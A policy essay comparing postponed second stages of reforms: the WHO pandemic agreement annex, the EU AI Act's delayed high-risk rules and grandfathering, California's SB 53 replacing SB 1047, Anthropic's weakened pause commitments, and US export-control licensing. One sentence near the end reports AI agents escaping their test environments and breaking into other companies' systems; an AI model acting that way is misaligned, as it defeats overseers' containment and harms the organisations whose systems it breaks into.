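A 2024 draft shows that WHO negotiators had been working on the principle that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed". The 2025 compromise relaxed this enough to let the Assembly settle the main text, but kept that text out of force. In the nuclear treaty, the waiting countries took on their duties before the other side had carried out its own, whereas both sides of the WHO agreement are waiting.

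The Assembly was supposed to consider the annex in May 2026, but negotiators told it they needed more time. The WHO's announcement, reproduced in Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026), proposed a new deadline of May 2027 or a special session before the end of 2026. On November 13, after two more weeks of talks, the WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) again gave May 2027 as the target.

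Some of the remaining disputes are about wording. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, describes an argument in September over whether the definition of a pathogen with pandemic potential should end in a list introduced by "including" or by "comprised of". Many developing countries preferred "comprised of" because it would fix the scope of everyone's duties. Many countries, especially developed ones, wanted governments to notify the WHO within 24 hours of identifying such a pathogen, while others wanted to assess the risk first. One delegate from a developing country told Ramakrishnan that the country could not accept a duty to share samples as long as richer countries refused to share benefits in the early stages of an outbreak.

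Linkage is working as intended here, because a country with something to lose is refusing to give up its samples for a vague promise. But a new pandemic could begin before the agreement is signed. The Assembly has only urged countries to act voluntarily if that happens, and voluntary sharing worked badly in 2021.

Whether the delay is worth it depends on how much linkage improves the chance of getting benefit-sharing. Suppose, with invented figures, that the main text would do 1 unit of good a year for the next 20 years, and that benefit-sharing would add another 1 a year. Without linkage, the main text starts immediately, and there is a 30% chance that benefit-sharing follows after two years. The expected total is 20 + 0.3 × 18 = 25.4. With linkage, both start after two years if the talks succeed, and neither starts if they fail. The expected total is then 36 times the chance of success,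 so linkage is better if that chance is above about 71%.

A country that values benefit-sharing at 2 a year would accept linkage at a lower chance of success, about 57%. A country that cares only about the main text would always reject linkage, because even if it were certain to succeed, the country would get 18 years of that text instead of 20. This helps explain why governments can disagree about linkage even when they agree about how the talks are going.

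Linking the two parts of a treaty also gives no leverage over a country that does not want the first part. The United States withdrew from the pandemic negotiations in January 2025, so the prospect of losing the agreement puts little pressure on its government. American companies could still sign contracts with the WHO.

### How the agreements differ

| | Nuclear treaty | UN Charter | Montreal Protocol | Pandemic Agreement |
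|---|---|---|---|---|
| What came first | A ban on new nuclear powers | The Charter, with the veto | Modest cuts in CFCs | A main text that is not yet in force |
| What came later, or should have | Disarmament | A review of the Charter | Full phase-outs and a fund | Rules for sharing samples and vaccines |
| Deadline for the later part | None | A vote in 1955, with no date for the conference itself | Regular reviews from 1990 | May 2026, now May 2027 |
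| What waiting countries could withhold | Renewal of the treaty, until 1995 | Very little after 1945 | Membership, and later compliance if aid failed | Their signatures and their samples |
| Who could block the later part | The nuclear powers | Any permanent member | No single country, for limits on listed chemicals | Any substantial group, since talks aim for consensus |
| Result by December 2026 | Far fewer warheads, but no disarmament and no current limits | No review conference, and one enlargement | Phase-outs nearly complete | No annex and no signatures |

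The waiting countries did best under the Montreal Protocol, where others still needed their cooperation after the first stage. Setting a date for the second stage did not help much by itself. The Charter set one, but the Assembly used the occasion only to choose a later date, which never came. In an AGI treaty, countries without AGI might be able to withhold minerals, sites for data centres, access to their markets or their own compliance with a ban. Their leverage would be greatest before they signed, and they could lose some of it if AGI made its owners less dependent on others.

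This comparison can suggest what negotiators should look for, but it can't show which feature explains the different outcomes. The Montreal Protocol differs from the nuclear treaty in every row of the table, and it also dealt with a far easier problem. Governments may have accepted strong procedures because they found it cheap to replace CFCs, in which case the same procedures would do much less for nuclear weapons or AGI. The fate of the pandemic annex is still unknown.

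The four cases are also hand-picked. They are famous, and people who argue about international reform already cite several of them. Including the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea would have made linkage look worse. The convention combined rules on navigation and fishing, which most governments wanted, with a plan to share the profits of deep-sea mining and make mining companies transfer technology to poorer countries. Most industrial countries stayed out because of the mining terms. The convention took effect only in 1994, after a further agreement removed the technology requirement, and the United States has still not joined.

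## What became of the postponed parts of AI rules and company promises

A legislature can delay the second stage of a law it has already passed, even when no treaty is involved, as the European Union did in July 2026.

### Europe's AI Act

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024 and takes effect in stages. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Act has banned a few practices since February 2025, including social scoring and, with some exceptions, software that reads workers' emotions. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models, which can do many tasks, have had to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the largest models have further duties on systemic risk. In August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to fine all these developers.

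The rules for high-risk uses, the part of the Act closest to systemic justice, were also due to start that month, but the EU postponed them. They cover software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan, and software used by the police. Providers of these systems will have to manage risks, check their data for bias, keep records and make sure that people can oversee the system.

| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Start now |
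|---|---|---|
| Bans on social scoring and similar practices | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Rules for hiring, credit, policing and other high-risk uses | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Rules for AI in regulated products, such as toys and medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Bans on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or of children | Not in the Act | December 2, 2026 |

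The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed the change on November 19, 2025. Parliament approved the final text on June 16, 2026, and the Council approved it on June 29. The regulation is dated July 8. It entered into force on July 27, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), six days before the main rules it postponed would have applied.

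According to the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the rules were delayed because the technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities that are supposed to enforce the rules. The Act makes general demands, such as an appropriate level of accuracy, and the standards turn them into tests that a company can run. Without them, a small firm selling recruitment software could have spent a lot of money in 2026 on the wrong checks.

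This is a respectable reason, but it applies more to some parts of the Act than to others. At most a few dozen companies build large general-purpose models, and one office in Brussels can supervise them. The high-risk rules cover thousands of companies and need authorities in 27 countries. Protection for job applicants was harder to organise, so it could arrive later without anyone deciding that they mattered less than catastrophic risk. The broader half of a reform will often be harder to organise.

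### Grandfathering under Article 111

Article 111 increases the effect of the 16-month delay. It exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start, unless their providers later change the design significantly. The original Act had this exemption too, but the later start means more systems will qualify.

The amendment also clarifies that the exemption applies to a type and model of system. Once a company has lawfully sold one copy, it can keep selling more without extra certification as long as the design stays the same. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless.

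Suppose two companies sell private employers software that ranks job applicants. One makes its first sale on December 1, 2027, and the other on December 3. The first could still sign up new customers in 2032 without ever having met the Act's requirements on bias, while the second would have to meet them from the start. Ordinary discrimination and privacy law would apply to both, but a rejected applicant would find it harder to learn what the first company's software had done.

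Some invented figures show how the delay and the exemption compound each other. If companies launch ten such systems a month and keep each design for five years, a 16-month delay lets 160 extra systems onto the market before the rules start. If all of them had to comply on the starting date, each would have operated outside the rules for eight months on average, or about 107 years in total. With the exemption, each stays outside the rules for its full five years, for a total of 800 years.

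Exemptions like this have lasted a long time in other fields. In the 1970s the US Congress set strict pollution standards for new power plants but exempted most existing ones unless their owners modified them. Many owners kept old plants running for decades and fought long court cases over which repairs counted as modifications. Software is replaced much sooner than a coal plant, and a provider that rebuilt its product around a newer model would probably lose the exemption, so the harm may fade within a few years. But a provider that discovers a bias in an exempt system has a reason not to change the design, which is contrary to the Act's purpose.

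Critics predicted this before the amendment passed. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) quotes Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, who called the provision "a loophole" and expected companies to rush their riskiest products to market. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, warned that a hiring system launched before the deadline might stay exempt from it indefinitely. Campaigners also blamed lobbying. By their count, 69% of Commission meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16% with non-governmental organisations.

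The meeting count shows who had access to the Commission, but it can't show that lobbying caused the delay, because the standards really were late. The exemption is harder to justify by the missing standards, which are a reason to give every provider more time but not to excuse some permanently. Legislators could have required private systems to comply by 2030, as they did for public authorities.

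The same amendment strengthened the Act in other places. Parliament and the Council added the two bans on sexual images, which took effect this week. A provider can break them without intending its product for this use if people can easily and predictably get such images from it and it lacks adequate safeguards. The EU's AI Office gained sole responsibility for supervising many systems whose developers also built the underlying model. It can now inspect offices, copy records and impose penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover for each day the company fails to comply. More companies are also allowed to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when they strictly need it to find and correct bias.

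The first law made later additions easier because it already had a list of banned practices and an office to enforce the bans. The additions also suggest that it helps when a practice has identifiable victims, causes public outrage and has few respectable defenders, as with "nudification" apps. Job applicants may benefit less, because those whom a program unfairly ranks 200th usually never find out.

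Legal 500 advises companies not to count on another extension, because the new dates are fixed and do not depend on the standards being ready. A fixed date is better than the "appropriate time" the UN General Assembly set for reviewing the UN Charter. But August 2026 was also a fixed date, and the EU postponed it in less than nine months.

### What California dropped

In California, the postponed parts were in SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that the legislature passed in August 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed on September 29. Newsom objected that it applied to the largest models however people used them, and might miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous. He then asked a group of experts for advice. Wiener later introduced SB 53, which Newsom signed on September 29, 2025.

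| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those training models with over 10^26 operations, at a cost above $100 million | Those using over 10^26 operations, with most duties only for companies earning above $500 million a year |
| Safety plan | Write it, follow it and publish a version | The same |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No such ban |
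| Emergency shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down before training it | No requirement |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None, though developers must describe any use of outside assessors |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Models used inside the company | Covered by the ban, except for training and testing | Regular summaries of the risks to a state office |
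| Cloud providers | Must identify customers who buy enough computing power to train such a model | No requirement |
| Whistleblowers | Protects employees and contractors | Protects employees who work on serious risks |
| Largest fines | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |
| Public computing cluster | Planned | Planned |

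SB 53 kept most of SB 1047's documentation and disclosure requirements. It dropped the rules that could have stopped a company from releasing a model, and the auditors who might have contradicted the company's account. Under SB 1047, a first violation that caused harm could have cost a developer $100 million if the computing power for the model cost $1 billion. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million.

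Still, the alternative to SB 53 in 2025 was probably no law, since the same governor had already rejected the stronger bill. The weaker law is also useful because a large developer can now be fined for breaking its own published safety plan, which gives some legal force to a promise that used to be voluntary.

Legislators have tried to bring back the missing parts, with little success so far. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but Wiener removed that requirement before the bill passed. New York's legislature approved its RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators bring it closer to SB 53. The changes removed the ban and cut the largest fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, but kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

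In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would restore outside review and let the commerce secretary suspend dangerous development, which goes further than SB 1047 did. Dario Amodei's plan for pacing the frontier includes similar powers. The draft bill that Anthropic has been showing to lawmakers uses the same casualty and damage thresholds as SB 53, so federal legislators can reuse a definition from a modest state law. But these are all still proposals, and the FRONTIER Act as introduced would have prevented California from restoring the missing parts itself.

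SB 53 includes a small second stage. From January 2027, state officials must publish yearly summaries of the incidents companies report and recommend whether to change the law's definitions. If the summaries describe serious failures, Wiener's successors will have better evidence for requiring audits than he had. If companies report very little, opponents can say the weak law was enough, though reports may be few only because nobody was checking.

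### Anthropic's promise to pause

Companies have also made promises about later stages. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) sorted AI models into safety levels, loosely based on those that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each higher level required stricter precautions. The company promised that if it became able to build stronger models before it could take the required precautions, it would pause training or delay release until it could.

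Anthropic also said it would not treat a dangerous model as acceptable just because other companies had released equally dangerous ones, since that could start a "race to the bottom". But it allowed for loosening the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state whose recklessness was about to cause a global catastrophe.

Anthropic's 2023 policy defined only the level that its models had reached and the next one, Level 3. The company promised to write tests for Level 4 before it first trained a Level 3 model. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in March 2025 the company dropped its promise to define each level in advance, because dangerous abilities did not come in neat groups. It promised to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its precautions. The promise not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards lasted until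 a complete rewrite of the policy in February 2026.

The current version, the ninth in under three years, took effect on July 8, 2026. It separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risk low. The company writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one developer paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Anthropic adds that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

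Anthropic's two remaining promises to delay both depend on competitors. They apply to a model it calls "highly capable", roughly one that could replace all the company's researchers or double the speed of AI progress.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe.
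- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safety measures, Anthropic will delay until its own are at least as good.

Neither promise covers a close race with a careless competitor, which is when a pause would hurt the company most. The 2023 policy would have required a pause in that case. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but it has not committed to doing so.

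Anthropic's reason for the change is good, but the company could have given the same reason in 2023, when it made the stronger promise partly to resist that reasoning. People who saw the 2023 policy as a reason to trust the company, or to wait for legislation, have lost part of what they relied on, and they had no vote on the change. Anthropic's board approves new versions of the policy after consulting the trust that elects most of the board.

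The new policy gives outsiders more information in exchange. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If the company justifies going ahead largely by pointing to its competitors' models, the board and the trust must both approve the report, and the company must describe what it has done to encourage regulation. It also publishes safety goals, which it calls public goals rather than hard commitments. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met one of them, an automated search for ways around its biological weapons safeguards, almost three months early.

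Anthropic has slowed down since then, though no promise required it to. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that on November 30 Amodei announced a pause in the general release of new frontier models, along with the six-week delay in training the next one. So the company still waits under its weaker policy. But it decided how long to wait and can stop waiting whenever it likes, and it has many new investors to satisfy because its shares began trading eleven days before the announcement.

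Voluntary rules can weaken the demand for laws, as Malhotra and colleagues found in other industries, but AI companies' safety policies also gave legislators something to copy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes these policies as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. In SB 53, California copied the duty to have a safety plan, which was the easiest part for companies to accept, and left out the promise to pause. Anthropic's policy is also less closely tied to the law than it appears, because the company uses separate documents to meet requirements such as SB 53's. A company can also rewrite its legally required plan, as long as it publishes the new version and explains the change.

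### A voluntary framework that hardened

In the United States, a weak measure became much stronger within weeks. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework", under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. On June 12 the Commerce Department used its export control powers to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and did not allow their return until July 1. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) concludes that the result is a licensing system in practice.

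SB 1047 would have barred companies from releasing unreasonably dangerous models, and two years later the federal government was keeping models off the market without any new law. That supports the claim that small first steps can lead to larger ones, at least for safety. But the framework may have had little to do with it. The Commerce Department relied on export controls it already had, and could have used them without the order.

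The way it hardened should also worry people who care about fair institutions. A company that wants to release a model can't look up the standard it has to meet, and neither can anyone who thinks officials approved a dangerous model. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government would not disclose how the arrangement works. Power moved from the companies to the president, but workers, states and the public gained no say in how he uses it. An administration could treat a critic's model more harshly than a friend's, and outsiders would struggle to prove it.

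On 29 September the president returned to voluntary promises, signing an accord at the White House with the leaders of companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the accord's main terms call for each company to set up strong internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them, and have a board committee review the results. Trump called it "morally binding". The accord's text also leaves room for a second stage, suggesting that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps".

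In July 2023, President Biden obtained voluntary pledges very similar to those in Trump's new accord, from many of the same companies. He followed them with an executive order, which Trump overrode after taking office. In *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, Sanger (2026) quotes Ben Buchanan, who helped write the pledges, as saying that the White House knew at the time they would not be enough. The pledges did lead to a stronger measure, as defenders of first steps would hope, but because it was an executive order, the next president could remove it without asking Congress. The new accord goes further than the 2023 pledges in one respect, because the companies also agreed to let outside experts work inside them and raise the alarm.

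### Britain's choice to go international first

Britain's Labour government promised in July 2024 to legislate for developers of the most powerful AI models, and a parliamentary committee called for an AI bill again in September 2026. But Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026).

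The Prime Minister's Office set out the international part in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026). Burnham wants countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact", which would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

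Britain has sensible reasons to seek an international agreement before writing its own rules. The leading developers are mostly American and Chinese, so a British law could not control much of what they do at home. If Britain wrote its rules first, it might have to rewrite them after an agreement. Burnham would also find it easier to ask other governments for compromises if he had not already committed to a position.

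Any large G20 member that delays the talks, such as the United States, China or Russia, will also delay British law, even though it has no vote in Parliament. G20 declarations are not binding, so even a successful summit might produce nothing that a British court could enforce.

Passing a British law first could also help the international talks. Governments copy texts that already exist, as American states copied company policies and then each other. A short law on incident reporting would show other countries how the duty worked and give Burnham something definite to offer them. The bill could let ministers adjust it to match a later agreement. If he wants to wait anyway, he could publish a draft and set a date for introducing it whatever the G20 decides. That would make it easier to tell whether he plans to legislate after the talks or is using them as an excuse not to.

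### How much two years can tell

The veto of SB 1047, the oldest of these postponements, is only a little over two years old. Farm workers' pensions and national carbon prices took much longer to arrive, so we can't conclude much from the lack of a second stage so far.

A rough calculation shows that a two-year delay is only weak evidence that a postponed reform will never pass. Suppose that half of all postponed reforms never pass, and that the rest take five years on average, with the same chance of passing each year. A reform that will eventually pass then has a 67% chance of not having passed after two years. Two years without it should therefore raise the estimated chance that it will never pass from 50% to about 60%. If the reforms that eventually pass take 18 years on average, the estimate rises only to about 53%.

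In California, New York and Anthropic's policy, duties to disclose information survived, while rules that would have stopped a company from doing something profitable weakened or disappeared. This fits the critics' view that people give up advantages only under pressure. It also fits a more innocent explanation, that officials know how to ask for a document but do not yet know how to decide whether a model is safe enough. If the innocent explanation is right, the missing rules should return as testing improves, but if the critics are right, better tests will not be enough without pressure.

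U.S. export controls are an exception, since they stopped a company from selling its best products. The government imposed them quickly, during a summer when AI agents escaped their test environments and broke into other companies' systems. Protections for workers and job applicants have moved more slowly or not at all, and no comparable alarm has yet sped them up.

A clearer test will come on December 2, 2027, when Europe's postponed rules are due to start. The standards should be ready by then, so another delay would be much harder to blame on their absence. If the rules do start on time, counting the hiring systems first sold in the preceding months will show how many companies took advantage of the postponement.
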